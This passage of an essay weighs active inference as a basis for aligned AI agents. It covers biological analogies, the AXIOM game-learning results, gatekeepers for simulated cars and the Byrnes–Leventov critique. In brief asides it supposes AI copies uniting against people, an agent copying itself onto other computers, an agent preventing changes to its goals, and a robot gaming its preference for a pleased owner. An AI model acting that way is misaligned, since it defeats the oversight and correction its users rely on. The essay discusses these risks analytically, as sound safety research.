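Here B is the benefit to the recipient, C is the loss to the actor, and r is how closely they are related. Full siblings have an r of 0.5 and clones have an r of 1, so selection can favour a cell's sacrifice whenever its clones gain more than it loses.

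An AI agent shares no genes with its user, but a designer can build in the kind of concern that relatives have for each other. In the prisoner's dilemma simulations by Albarracin and colleagues, each agent gave its partner's score a weight of λ and its own a weight of 1 − λ. Such an agent will accept a cost C to give its partner a benefit B when λB > (1 − λ)C, so λ/(1 − λ) has the same role as relatedness, r, in Hamilton's rule. The agent treats its partner like a sibling when λ is one third and like a clone when λ is one half. AI agents therefore don't need the evolutionary history of cells to value others, provided that designers can set such a weight reliably, but a large neural network may have no single number to set.

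Copying agents is a less reliable way to get the same result. Developers can run thousands of identical copies of an AI model, which are more alike than any two cells, but identical preferences didn't stop the two robots from competing for the charger. If copies did treat each other as family, they could unite against people.

Cells also depend on the body's survival. A tumour usually dies with its host, and a healthy liver cell's genes reach the next generation only through the body's eggs or sperm. An AI agent that could copy itself to another company's computers would not depend on its group in this way. It would be more like the rare cancers that spread between animals and so outlive their hosts.

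Bodies have competed for more than half a billion years, and those whose cells cooperated well left more descendants. Developers could similarly train many groups of agents and keep the most successful. But they would be selecting for whatever they measured. In simulations by Krueger and colleagues, recommenders under selection became more accurate but also changed their users more.

Selection has also given bodies ways to police their cells. Many cells with damaged DNA trigger their own deaths, and immune cells kill some of those that don't, though some cancers still develop. People can shut down a misbehaving AI agent if they detect it in time and it can't resist. However, policing protects the group's goal even when the goal is bad. If eight robots had the goal of emptying every desk and one refused to discard papers the owners might want, the group would treat that robot as the defector,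 although it was the only one protecting the owners.

Few people would want to be as subordinate to a group as cells are to a body. Levin describes a proposal that multicellular life arose from the drive to minimise surprise. A cell's least surprising neighbour is a copy of itself, so it can make its environment predictable by surrounding itself with its offspring and keeping them from multiplying. An AI system that treated people this way would make them more alike and restrict what they could do.

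Proponents of the analogy reply that groups benefit from differences. Friston and colleagues insist on individuality in their 2022 white paper, partly because each person knows things that others don't. Levin warns that too much sharing produces "a homogenous soup", and says each part of a larger self keeps its own identity by restricting the information it receives from its neighbours. Doctor and colleagues ask whether people would want to merge with other selves at all, and leave the question open.

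These replies are arguments against making everyone the same, but the members of a group can differ and still have little choice. The eight simulated cells became different because the finished creature needed a head, a body and a tail. A person assigned a role in this way might prefer another one.

### A theory of groups and their members

Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group in Prague, thinks researchers lack the mathematics to describe a good relationship between a group and its members. He calls this missing subject hierarchical agency. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), he told Filan that game theory works well for agents at the same level, such as two people or two companies, but is much less useful for a company and its employees, where the larger agent consists of the smaller ones. Free-energy equilibrium likewise describes how agents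 respond to one another, but not how a group changes what its members want.

Other theories cover part of this relationship. Social choice theory, which includes the study of voting, shows how members' preferences combine into a group decision, but it can't easily express what it means for a company to want its employees to be more loyal. Market models include influence in both directions between traders and the market, but Kulveit thinks buying and selling is too limited a form of interaction to represent most groups.

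He uses a cult to show why this matters. The members approve of what they do and want what the cult wants, so a test for agreement alone would not detect a problem. Yet the cult has gained agency by taking it from its members. A well-functioning family, by contrast, makes its members more able to act. A group can also fail because its parts have too much agency, and Kulveit describes cancer as a case where one part breaks its contract with the rest.

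A theory of hierarchical agency would need a way to measure this gain or loss. Empowerment, which Wilson and colleagues calculated for an agent in a maze, would not capture what is wrong with the cult, because it counts options whether or not the agent would ever choose them. A member who can stay, leave or call the police, with a different predictable result each time, has as much empowerment as the maze agent had after visiting the cue, even if the cult persuades the member never to consider leaving. An AI system could likewise reshape people's goals to match those of a group without reducing their measured empowerment.

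Kulveit hopes to build the theory on mathematics related to active inference, but in 2024 he called the project "a bit of a moonshot" and said his group had not yet succeeded. He expects the problem to become more pressing as companies and governments use AI for more of their thinking, because they now have to treat people fairly well partly because they depend on human brains. Similarly, he expects countries that get their wealth from oil or diamonds to be less democratic on average because they depend less on their citizens. Filan pointed out that Norway and Australia are democracies with plenty of natural resources. Kulveit replied that it may help to have good institutions before the resources become important, which suggests that people should secure their rights before organisations can run without them.

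## What has been built and how far it scales

Organisations tend to give work to whichever AI systems do it best, so a safer kind of agent helps only if it can do work that people want done. Most active inference agents have worked in small grids or mazes, using models that researchers wrote by hand for a single task. *AXIOM* (2025), from researchers at VERSES and three universities, introduced an agent that learns ten arcade games from screen pixels without a neural network.

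### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM starts from the assumption that a game consists of objects that move in simple ways and only occasionally affect one another. Its generative model has four parts:

- A slot model groups the pixels into objects, each with a position, colour and shape.
- An identity model sorts the objects into types, so that whatever the agent learns about one red ball applies to the next.
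- A transition model holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, each with its own linear equation.
- A recurrent model predicts which motion an object will follow next and whether the agent will score. It uses the object's type, the nearest other object and the agent's action.

Each part explains its data with a set of components, and AXIOM adds components as it meets things that the existing ones explain badly. It creates a new one when

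best ln p(y | component) < ln p₀(y) + ln α

Here y is the new observation, p₀(y) is its probability under an empty component, and α sets how readily the model grows. Suppose a ball reverses direction, an empty component gives this a probability of 0.01, and α is 0.1. The threshold is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If the best-fitting existing motion, "falling", gives the reversal a probability of 0.0002, AXIOM adds a new motion for it.

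Every 500 frames, AXIOM also looks for components it can merge. If it has lost points when a ball hit several places along the bottom of the screen, it can combine these events into one rule for the whole bottom edge.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates between 64 and 512 possible futures and picks the one with the lowest expected free energy. This quantity is lower for futures expected to yield more points or more information about how objects interact. The game supplies the points, as it would for a reinforcement learning agent, so the experiment doesn't test whether a designer can express what people want as prior preferences.

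### Ten games in 10,000 steps

The researchers wrote ten games that use plain coloured shapes and that a person could master in minutes. *Natural Building Blocks for Structured World Models* (2025) describes them as simplified Atari-style games. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The researchers compared AXIOM with two neural network systems known for learning quickly: BBF, which learns which actions lead to reward without modelling the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model of the game. The table gives the total points over the 10,000 steps, averaged over ten runs.

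| Game | AXIOM | AXIOM without the information term | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 | −71 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | 8 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −7 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −32 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 190 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 200 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | 207 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 216 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 181 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −43 | −96 | −55 |

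The standard version of AXIOM had the highest average of the three systems in six games and tied for the highest in two. The paper claims that it did at least as well as its rivals in every game, but these averages put it behind both of them in Cross and Drive. In games where BBF and DreamerV3 had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps, they improved with more practice. The results therefore show that AXIOM learns faster, but not that it ends up playing better.

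Removing the information term raised AXIOM's average in eight of the ten games, although the gain was clearly larger than the variation between runs only in Cross and Drive. The researchers explain that the term drew the agent towards informative situations in which it lost points. The desk-clearing robot had the same problem when it discarded papers partly to find out whether anyone wanted them.

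AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, while BBF has 6.5 million and DreamerV3 has 420 million. AXIOM updates its model in 18 milliseconds per step, compared with 135 for BBF. But planning adds another 252 to 534 milliseconds, so AXIOM takes two to four times as long per step as BBF, which doesn't plan. VERSES published the code for both the agent and the games, so other researchers can check these results.

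### Household robots and a bouncing ball

Later in 2025, Pezzato, Çatal and colleagues reported results for a simulated household robot in *Mobile Manipulation with Active Inference for Long-Horizon Rearrangement Tasks*. The robot had to tidy five objects, move groceries in and out of a fridge, and set a table with a bowl from a closed drawer and an apple from a closed fridge. Its model has several levels, and the action chosen at one level becomes the preference of the level below. The top level might choose to pick up the bowl. A middle level then chooses a direction to approach it from, and the bottom level moves the wheels and arm. If a grasp fails, the robot tries another direction.

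Pezzato and colleagues, who all worked at VERSES, report that the robot outperformed the best earlier methods on all three tasks without prior training. However, each task specified where every object was and where it had to go, so the robot could tidy a house without having to work out what the owner wanted to keep. It also planned its routes with A*, a standard pathfinding algorithm, instead of active inference.

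In *JAXbounce* (October 2026), Kaul, Klar and colleagues at the University of Glasgow see a need for harder tests of active inference agents, noting that earlier ones had played games like Pong on grids as small as five by six squares. They built a version with continuous movement, in which an agent slides a bat to catch a falling ball, and ran more than 10,000 simulations with various kinds of noise. They report that the agents kept pursuing their preference for catching the ball as uncertainty increased. This task is still far simpler than most paid work. The code is public.

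### VERSES and its products

Evidence from industry is weaker, because it comes from company announcements. VERSES sold a product called Genius, which it said could make reliable predictions and decisions under uncertainty. According to VERSES AI's *VERSES® Expands Commercial Relationship with Major Global Investment Firm* (2026), an unnamed firm bought an enterprise licence in June 2025 and extended its consulting arrangement in April 2026. VERSES had built the firm a causal model of financial markets to help it allocate its assets. The announcement gives no performance figures, and one aim of the new phase was to assess how effective the models were.

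Two months later, VERSES AI ended its AI operations. In July 2026, it described itself as a company that had "previously developed" intelligent systems. It is therefore no longer developing Genius, and people outside the company will have to do any further work on AXIOM.

### Gatekeepers for self-driving cars

The games and household tasks measured what agents could do, not whether they were safe. Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, tested a safety mechanism directly. They gave simulated self-driving cars "gatekeepers", separate programs that estimate the danger ahead and can change how a car drives. Their general measure of risk at one moment is

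risk = −E[ln C(o)] ± (1/β) × expected information gain

C(o) is the preferred probability of an outcome, and β controls how much information matters. A gatekeeper adds up the risk over future steps, giving later steps less weight. With a minus sign, the measure is expected free energy. Walters and colleagues suggest that a plus sign, which penalises information, may be better where unexpected behaviour is dangerous. For the desk-clearing robot, with β at 1, the two versions give these scores:

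| Plan | Information rewarded | Information penalised |
|---|---|---|
| Discard | 1.30 | 2.65 |
| Leave | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| Ask | 0.13 | 1.47 |

Penalising information stops the robot from discarding the papers when it can't ask. But it also reduces the advantage of asking over leaving them alone from 1.54 to 0.19 nats, so even a small penalty for interrupting the owner would stop the robot from asking.

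The gatekeepers had complete information in their simulations, so Walters and colleagues dropped the information term and used neither version in the experiment. They acknowledge that the remaining measure is identical to time-discounted expected utility.

Walters and colleagues simulated a highway with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic, and the other twelve started in "Hotshot" mode, following other cars closely and changing lanes aggressively. Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures of ten steps each and averaged its estimate of risk with those of nearby gatekeepers. It switched its car to "Defensive" mode when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when it fell below 1.8. The loss it was designed to avoid combined crashes, driving too close to other cars and straying from a target speed. The researchers ran each arrangement 1,200 times, for up to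 80 steps per run.

| Arrangement of the twelve cars | Result |
|---|---|
| Always Hotshot | Good speed, but substantially more crashes than Defensive |
| Four with gatekeepers | Slightly fewer crashes than always Hotshot |
| Twelve with gatekeepers | About as few crashes as always Defensive in the first half, then more; lower loss than either fixed mode |
| Always Defensive | Fewest crashes, but slower |

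If avoiding crashes were all that mattered, the cars should all have driven defensively. The gatekeepers achieved a better compromise between speed and safety under the weights the researchers chose, with typically 10–40% of the cars in Defensive mode at any time.

Averaging risk among neighbours can also hide the danger to one car. If one car's risk is 4 and its three neighbours' are 1 each, the average is 1.75, so the endangered car stays in Hotshot mode.

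Very little of the result depends on active inference. The cars followed fixed driving rules, and any program with a traffic simulator could have calculated the expected loss. Walters and colleagues also propose hiding a gatekeeper's preferences from the agent it supervises so that the agent can't exploit them, but these cars could not learn, so they could not have exploited them. The information term, which separates active inference from ordinary planning, contributed little to the other results either. AXIOM usually scored higher without it, and Kaul and colleagues left it out of most of their experiments.

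### Why larger problems are harder

An agent that scores its plans one by one can't score them all when the plans are long. In JAXbounce, a plan can be 100 moves long. Even if the bat could only go left, go right or stay still, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ plans, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The agents sampled at most 400. Predicting every step of 400 such plans takes 40,000 predictions before each move. The game has 60 moves per second, so playing in real time would require 2.4 million predictions per second.

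Planning in levels, as the household robot does, greatly reduces the number of plans an agent has to consider. If a designer divides 100 moves into ten stages of ten moves and the agent plans each stage separately, it has only 10 × 3¹⁰, or 590,490, plans to consider. But someone has to choose the stages, and a good plan may not fit them. For example, the quickest way to clear two desks may be to work on both at once.

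An agent that learns its own model also has too many possible structures to search them all. AXIOM avoids most of this search because its designers fixed the model's overall structure, so it only has to learn which objects, motions and interactions to include. Predicting an object's motion from its nearest neighbour works for a ball and a paddle, but whether a contract is rubbish may depend on a phone call last week and another contract in a different building.

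*AXIOM* acknowledges that its basic assumptions were engineered by hand, and says that more complex games such as Minecraft will need methods for learning them from data. One of its tests shows how valuable such knowledge can be. Giving each game its own tuned value for the distance at which objects interact raised the agent's score from −68 to −18 in Cross and from −49 to −22 in Drive. Developers could not tune a general assistant this way for every task its users might invent.

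De Vries proposes splitting inference into many small, local calculations. A robot that runs out of time or power could then interrupt them and use whatever belief it has reached. This would make delays less damaging, but he presents no benchmark comparisons with existing methods.

### Adding neural networks

Large neural models can already do many tasks that active inference agents can't. In March 2026, de Vries wrote that systems based on language models rivalled or exceeded human experts at processing documents and developing code. He sees more room for active inference in robotics, since he thinks a team of toddlers would probably beat the world's best humanoid robots at football. But some of the most serious safety problems come from language-model agents, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, and better robots would not replace those agents.

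Designers can make active inference agents more capable by adding neural networks. One of the JAXbounce agents uses a network to turn an image of the game into four numbers, including the positions of the ball and the bat. For a 64-by-64 image, the network has about 533,000 weights. An auditor can still read where the agent believes the ball is, but can't easily see why it believes that. *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model* (2025) uses a network to generate actions for robot navigation by gradually removing noise from random ones. If a network proposes the actions, even an agent with good preferences can choose only among those proposals. An agent's explicit model therefore guarantees less as networks do more of the agent's work.

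A possible compromise is to put a language model inside an active inference controller. Wen proposes a hierarchy of language-model agents in which preferences pass down from human values at the top. The proposal is untested, and the language model's weights would still determine how each agent acted on those preferences.

A designer could instead keep the controller's model numerical and use the language model only as a sensor. Suppose a language model reads the top sheet of each stack and, in tests, reports "rubbish" for 99.5% of rubbish stacks and 0.5% of wanted ones. The desk-clearing robot puts these figures in its likelihood array A. Starting from even odds, a report of "rubbish" raises its belief that the stack is rubbish to 99.5%. This is above the 98.3% at which it stops asking, so it discards the stack. If the robot then moves to an office with unfamiliar contracts, the language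 model might mistake 20% of wanted stacks for rubbish. The controller's calculation would still be easy to audit, but because it uses the old figures, one in six of the stacks it discards without asking would be wanted.

The controller has even less influence if the language model also carries out the work. The controller could decide that a desk should be cleared, but the language model would decide how. A gatekeeper could try to predict the consequences, as it did for the cars, where each check took 1,280 simulated steps. That is practical for cars that follow simple rules. If a language model needed one second to compute each step, a check would take 21 minutes of computing. Even then, the prediction would be useful only if the model behaved in the simulation as it would in the office.

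## Whether the proposals restate known alignment problems

Critics think active inference has the same faults as every other way of giving an agent a goal. On this view, writing goals as probabilities changes the notation but not the hard problems. A designer still has to specify what people want, and a robot that prefers to see a pleased owner can satisfy that preference by looking at a portrait of the owner smiling. An agent that learns goals from people still has to choose among many preferences that fit the same behaviour, and if it foresees a change to its goals, it still has a reason to prevent that change. A controller that relies on a language model also inherits that model's faults.

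### From rewards to preferences

The critique has a formal basis. Suppose a designer has a reward r(o) for each outcome and makes each prior preference proportional to the exponential of that reward:

C(o) = e^(r(o)/α) / Z

The temperature α sets how strongly the agent prefers higher rewards, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

ln C(o) = r(o)/α − ln Z

Z is the same for every plan, so the plan with the highest expected log preference also has the highest expected reward. *Mind Dreamer* (2026) uses this substitution to recover a standard form of reinforcement learning from active inference. In *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026) rewrite expected reward in the same way and describe the result as the foundation of active inference.

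If α is 1 and a neutral owner is assigned a value of 0, the desk-clearing robot's preferences convert to the values used in the off-switch example, 1.44 for a pleased owner and −2.94 for an upset one. Discarding a stack that is 60% likely to be rubbish then has an expected reward of −0.32, and leaving it has an expected reward of 0. Reversing the signs and adding ln Z (1.66) gives 1.98 for discarding the stack and 1.66 for leaving it, the same scores as those calculated from the robot's preferences.

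Replacing a reward function with prior preferences also preserves any mistakes in the reward function. The cleaning robot that earned a point for every bare desk becomes an active inference robot whose prior preferences (C) are 73% for bare and 27% for covered, and it still clears desks whose owners needed what was on them. Shin and colleagues call the ambiguity of prior preferences a common limitation of earlier work on active inference. Their remedy, learning from experts, resembles inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from expert behaviour.

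Reinforcement learning researchers already had a method for treating decisions as inference, called control as inference. It adds an imaginary event called success, whose probability is the exponential of the reward, and works out which actions are probable given that the agent succeeds. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) shows that one published version of active inference is a special case of this method.

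Beren Millidge's doctoral thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), points out that control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and conditions it on success, while active inference writes the goals into the model itself, which biases it. If implemented literally, this could make an agent prone to wishful thinking. Suppose the robot used C as its prior belief about the owner, then saw an expression equally likely on a pleased or an upset face but never seen on a neutral one. It would put the odds that the owner was pleased at 80 to 1. Software such as pymdp avoids this by using C only to score plans, which separates goals from beliefs much as reinforcement learning does.

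### Byrnes and Leventov

The best-known version of the critique is Steven Byrnes's *Why I’m not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Byrnes, an AI safety researcher with a background in physics, accepts that part of the brain may perform approximate Bayesian inference, but he objects to the free-energy principle as a theory of everything the brain does. He argues that the principle is true by definition of anything that keeps itself intact, so anyone can derive its consequences from that fact without mentioning free energy. Noether's theorem, which links symmetries in physics to conservation laws, also follows from its premises, but physicists who avoid it end up proving it again. Byrnes has found no comparable use for the free-energy principle.

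Byrnes's engineering example is a thermostat, which one can describe as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true. Suppose its spring sticks, or two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater turns on, or the heater can start only once an hour. Byrnes expects engineers to work out the effects easily if they think about feedback, and with great difficulty if they think about predictions. He once designed an unusually complicated control system and says active inference would not have helped. He makes the same argument about a lizard that regulates its temperature by reinforcement learning. In June 2026 he revised that example so that the lizard's brain follows every step of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

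Byrnes also argues that perception and action need different algorithms. An agent that makes a wrong prediction can learn from the observation what it should have predicted, but a failed action doesn't show it which other action would have worked. A programmer therefore still has to solve two problems, even though one equation can describe both processes.

Leventov replied point by point in 2023. He agrees that the free-energy principle is unfalsifiable, but he separates it from active inference, which also assumes that an agent has beliefs about the future and chooses actions that minimise expected free energy. He thinks control theory is less adequate for neural networks, which developers train instead of designing part by part. He argues that even where perception and action use separate algorithms, researchers have to understand the system they form together. He also values generality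 because nobody knows what architecture the first highly capable AI will have. In his view, the concept of reward fits reinforcement learning agents but not language models, while active inference can describe the goals of both.

The crux was whether a thermostat counts as an active inference agent. Byrnes asked for an example of something that maintains itself but isn't an active inference agent, and said he would have guessed a room with a thermostat and a heater. Leventov counts even that as one. He conceded that the description would be unhelpful, but not that it would be wrong, because active inference is a mathematical generalisation of feedback control. This keeps the theory general, but if a thermostat qualifies, overseers learn almost nothing about what an AI system will do from knowing that it is an active inference agent.

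A participant in a 2018 discussion of Kulveit's ideas raised a similar difficulty. At least one version of active inference reproduces expected-utility planning exactly, so the two predict people's actions equally well. Other versions make distinctive predictions, such as that animals seek out what is familiar. The participant thought this prediction was probably wrong, because evolution would tend to favour curiosity.

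### A theory that fits every agent

Da Costa and colleagues see this generality as a strength. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa and colleagues argue that any reinforcement learning agent that meets their assumptions behaves like an active inference agent under some model. They assume that the agent and its surroundings form a random process, that a sufficiently detailed history of the surroundings determines everything the agent observes and does, and that the possible histories can be counted. From this they derive

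−ln P(a | h) = E[ln P(s | a, h) − ln P(s, o | h)]

Here h is the agent's history so far, a is a course of action, and s and o are the external states and observations. The average is over the states and observations that would follow from a. The left side is small when the agent is likely to choose a. The right side is the expected free energy if we read P(s, o | h) as the agent's preferences.

But P(s, o | h) is the probability of what will happen, given how this agent tends to behave. Suppose one robot discards 99% of stacks whatever they contain. Under this definition it prefers a world of discarded stacks, and its expected free energy is 0.01 for discarding a stack and 4.61 for leaving it. For a robot that leaves 99% of stacks, these scores are reversed. Both robots minimise expected free energy regardless of what their owners want, so the framework can't make either of them safe.

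The equivalence shows that a suitable model exists, but it also doesn't make an agent readable, because a neural network trained by reinforcement learning doesn't store that model anywhere an auditor could look it up. Leventov's *The two conceptions of Active Inference* distinguishes active inference as an architecture from active inference as a theory. The theory covers such a network, but only the architecture has arrays that people can read.

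An auditor who sees only an agent's behaviour can't separate its beliefs from its preferences. Rosas and colleagues generalise this point by describing a family of transformations that change an agent's probabilities and utilities together without changing its choices. For example, suppose one robot thinks a stack of papers is 60% likely to be rubbish, and values discarding rubbish at +1, discarding wanted papers at −1 and leaving the stack at 0. Another robot thinks the stack is 82% likely to be rubbish, and values the same outcomes at +0.67, −2 and 0. Both discard the stack. An auditor could tell the two robots apart from an explicit model, but only because its designer stored the beliefs and preferences separately.

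Millidge, who also co-wrote the white paper by Friston and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion by building agents. In *A Retrospective on Active Inference* (2024), he recalls starting his doctorate hoping that active inference would improve on reinforcement learning (RL). He replaced the tables of probabilities in active inference with neural networks and got results much like those of deep reinforcement learning, which also uses neural networks. He concluded that the ability to handle larger problems depends on the generative model a designer chooses, and that active inference is "essentially isomorphic to RL".

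### What the information term adds

The conversion between rewards and preferences covers only part of expected free energy (G). The other part rewards the agent for learning. *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf, 2026) shows that this part still fits within modern reinforcement learning theory, at least for agents that adjust their actions to what they observe. In a convex Markov decision process, the objective can depend on the whole pattern of states an agent visits, instead of adding up a fixed reward for each state.

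Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a T-shaped maze. One arm pays the agent $1,000 per step spent there, and the other costs it $1,000 per step. The agent has two moves and doesn't know which arm is which. It can visit a cue and then collect $1,000 for certain, or it can try an arm and end up with $2,000 or nothing. According to the paper, an active inference agent visits the cue, while a reward maximiser makes its first move at random. An agent that maximises reward plus information always leaves the starting point, but has no preference between the cue and the arms.

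The comparison overstates the difference because the reward maximiser judges its first move only by the immediate payoff. If it planned both moves, it would leave even without a bonus for information, since the cue and the arms lead to an average of $1,000 and staying put leads to an average of $0.

The claim that the active inference agent is more cautious is also doubtful. If log preferences equal the payoffs up to a constant, G is the negative of the sum of reward and information. The cue and the arms therefore have the same G, and the agent prefers the cue only if losses count for more than gains of the same size.

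Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge that a designer can get identical behaviour from a reward maximiser by penalising the starting point by $1 and raising the loss to $1,001. They object that nobody can say whether the right figure is 1,001 or 1,005, and that this kind of tuning can have unexpected results in complex environments. They would rather use the true reward and rely on the objective to produce cautious behaviour. That is reasonable when the reward is money, but an assistant that serves people has no true reward, so its designer has to choose the numbers in C.

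The information term also makes the scale of the rewards matter. Tripling every reward never changes what a pure reward maximiser does, but it does change what the desk-clearing robot does when it can't ask. The advantage of leaving the stack rises from 0.32 to 0.95 nats, which is more than the 0.67 nats of information the robot would get by discarding it, so the robot now leaves the stack. In the maze, where the payoffs are in the thousands and the agent can learn at most 0.69 nats about the arms, the information term would hardly matter. Active inference does not settle how much reward a nat of information is worth, so someone has to decide.

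Millidge tried to derive the information term from first principles and concluded that it doesn't follow directly from standard Bayesian inference, and that existing derivations were either wrong or largely assumed their conclusion. He traced the term to what he calls divergence objectives, which make an agent match a desired distribution instead of maximising utility. He sees no particular practical advantage in this approach over giving a reinforcement learning agent an exploration bonus when it needs one. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) similarly reports that active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard benchmarks.

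### Guarantees, algorithms and predictions

A new vocabulary can still be worthwhile if it leads to something the old one lacked, such as a guarantee about how an agent will behave, a runnable algorithm, or a prediction that an experiment could refute.

| Active inference term | Usual counterpart | What is new |
|---|---|---|
| Prior preferences (C) | Reward or utility function | Nothing; each converts into the other |
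| Expected free energy (G) | Expected reward plus an exploration bonus | A specific bonus, measured in the same units as the preferences |
| Generative model | World model in model-based reinforcement learning | Algorithms that quickly learn small, structured models, such as AXIOM |
| Preferences learned from experience | Reward learning | An algorithm, Pepper, that makes agents prefer whatever they encounter often |
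| Well-being as model evidence | Inferred human utility | A prediction that people are better off when their observations are more probable |
| Asking when uncertain | Value of information; the off-switch game | A reason to seek information the agent will never use, even when getting it does harm |
| Self-evidencing | Self-preservation as an instrumental goal | No new prediction about which AI systems will resist shutdown |
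| Belief sharing | Distributed Bayesian estimation | Simulated agents that learn a common set of signals |
| Free-energy equilibrium | Nash and quantal response equilibria | One definition for agents with limited rationality and mistaken models |
| Nested Markov blankets | Social choice theory and theories of organisations | No working theory yet of how a group changes its members' goals |
| Gatekeeper's risk measure | Time-discounted expected utility | Nothing in the version that researchers tested |

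None of the new items guarantees that an agent will be safe. Wu and colleagues' theorem is about how well a team explores, and the theorems about deferring to people and accepting shutdown come from work on agents with utility functions.

The algorithms are more substantial. But AXIOM learns fast because of its structured model, and a reinforcement learning agent could use the same kind of model.

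The prediction about well-being matters most for alignment, because an assistant built on that prediction would act on it. Researchers could test whether people whose lives become more predictable are better off by measures other than predictability, while holding income, health and companionship constant.

### The defenders' replies

Leventov's main defence is that active inference gives researchers a common language for beliefs and goals. When a reader asked why a goal shouldn't simply be a utility function, he answered that an agent can apply one only to its observations, and that real goals are almost never sharply defined. But a utility function can take observations as input and vary gradually across them, as the conversion from C to rewards shows.

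Jeff Beck, who joined the discussion of Byrnes's post, offered a better argument for formal definitions. Mathematicians didn't discover that their intuitive idea of a set led to contradictions until they tried to formalise it, and intuitive ideas of belief and agency might have similar flaws. Byrnes replied that if he understands a robot's algorithm well enough, he can predict its behaviour without deciding what it believes. That is true of a thermostat, but overseers rarely understand the algorithms that large neural networks learn. A common language could help them if they had a reliable way to measure beliefs and preferences inside these networks.

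Beck also suggested a way to build a safer agent. Developers would record what people do in a job and what results, then train an agent to reproduce the distribution of both actions and outcomes. Next, they would train it to achieve slightly better outcomes while keeping the distribution of actions the same. If a human cleaner discards 30 of every 100 stacks and receives five complaints, for example, the robot would also have to discard 30 but receive only one complaint, so it would need to choose the stacks more carefully. It could not avoid complaints by intimidating the owners, because the cleaner never did that.

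Byrnes doubted that this would work for an AI that does research. Much of what researchers do is thinking, which nobody can record, and an invention is by definition missing from the records. Beck accepted that some outcomes would be out of reach and that developers might have to proceed in small steps. His proposal is usable, but other methods already do something similar. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalise a model for moving too far from an earlier version that imitated human text.

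A second defence is that active inference has uncertainty built in. Millidge doubts the theory but thinks alignment researchers undervalue the Bayesian approach behind it. He argues that many alignment problems arise because an AI ignores or misjudges its uncertainty, for instance about its own utility function, and that sensible priors would keep it from pursuing a badly specified goal to extremes. However, a standard active inference agent is uncertain about the world, while its preferences (C) are fixed. The desk-clearing robot can be uncertain about whether its owner wants a stack only because the designer made "wanted" a hidden state. It isn't uncertain about how bad it is to upset someone, because the designer set that value to 0.01. The robot in the off-switch game is also uncertain about what the human wants, and it doesn't use active inference.

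The third defence is that one theory covers both individuals and groups, so researchers would not have to switch between decision theory, game theory and social choice theory. But using the same equations at every level doesn't protect a group's members, since the group's total free energy can fall while some members do worse.

Leventov himself calls active inference "doomed" as a fully general theory of agency. The theory assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one consistent probability distribution, and he thinks most minds can't. He compares it to Newtonian mechanics, which physicists still use even though it isn't true in general. The problem is worse for groups. If a company's sales department expects demand to double and its finance department expects it to halve, no single distribution describes what both departments believe, and the company may act on either forecast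 depending on who makes the decision.
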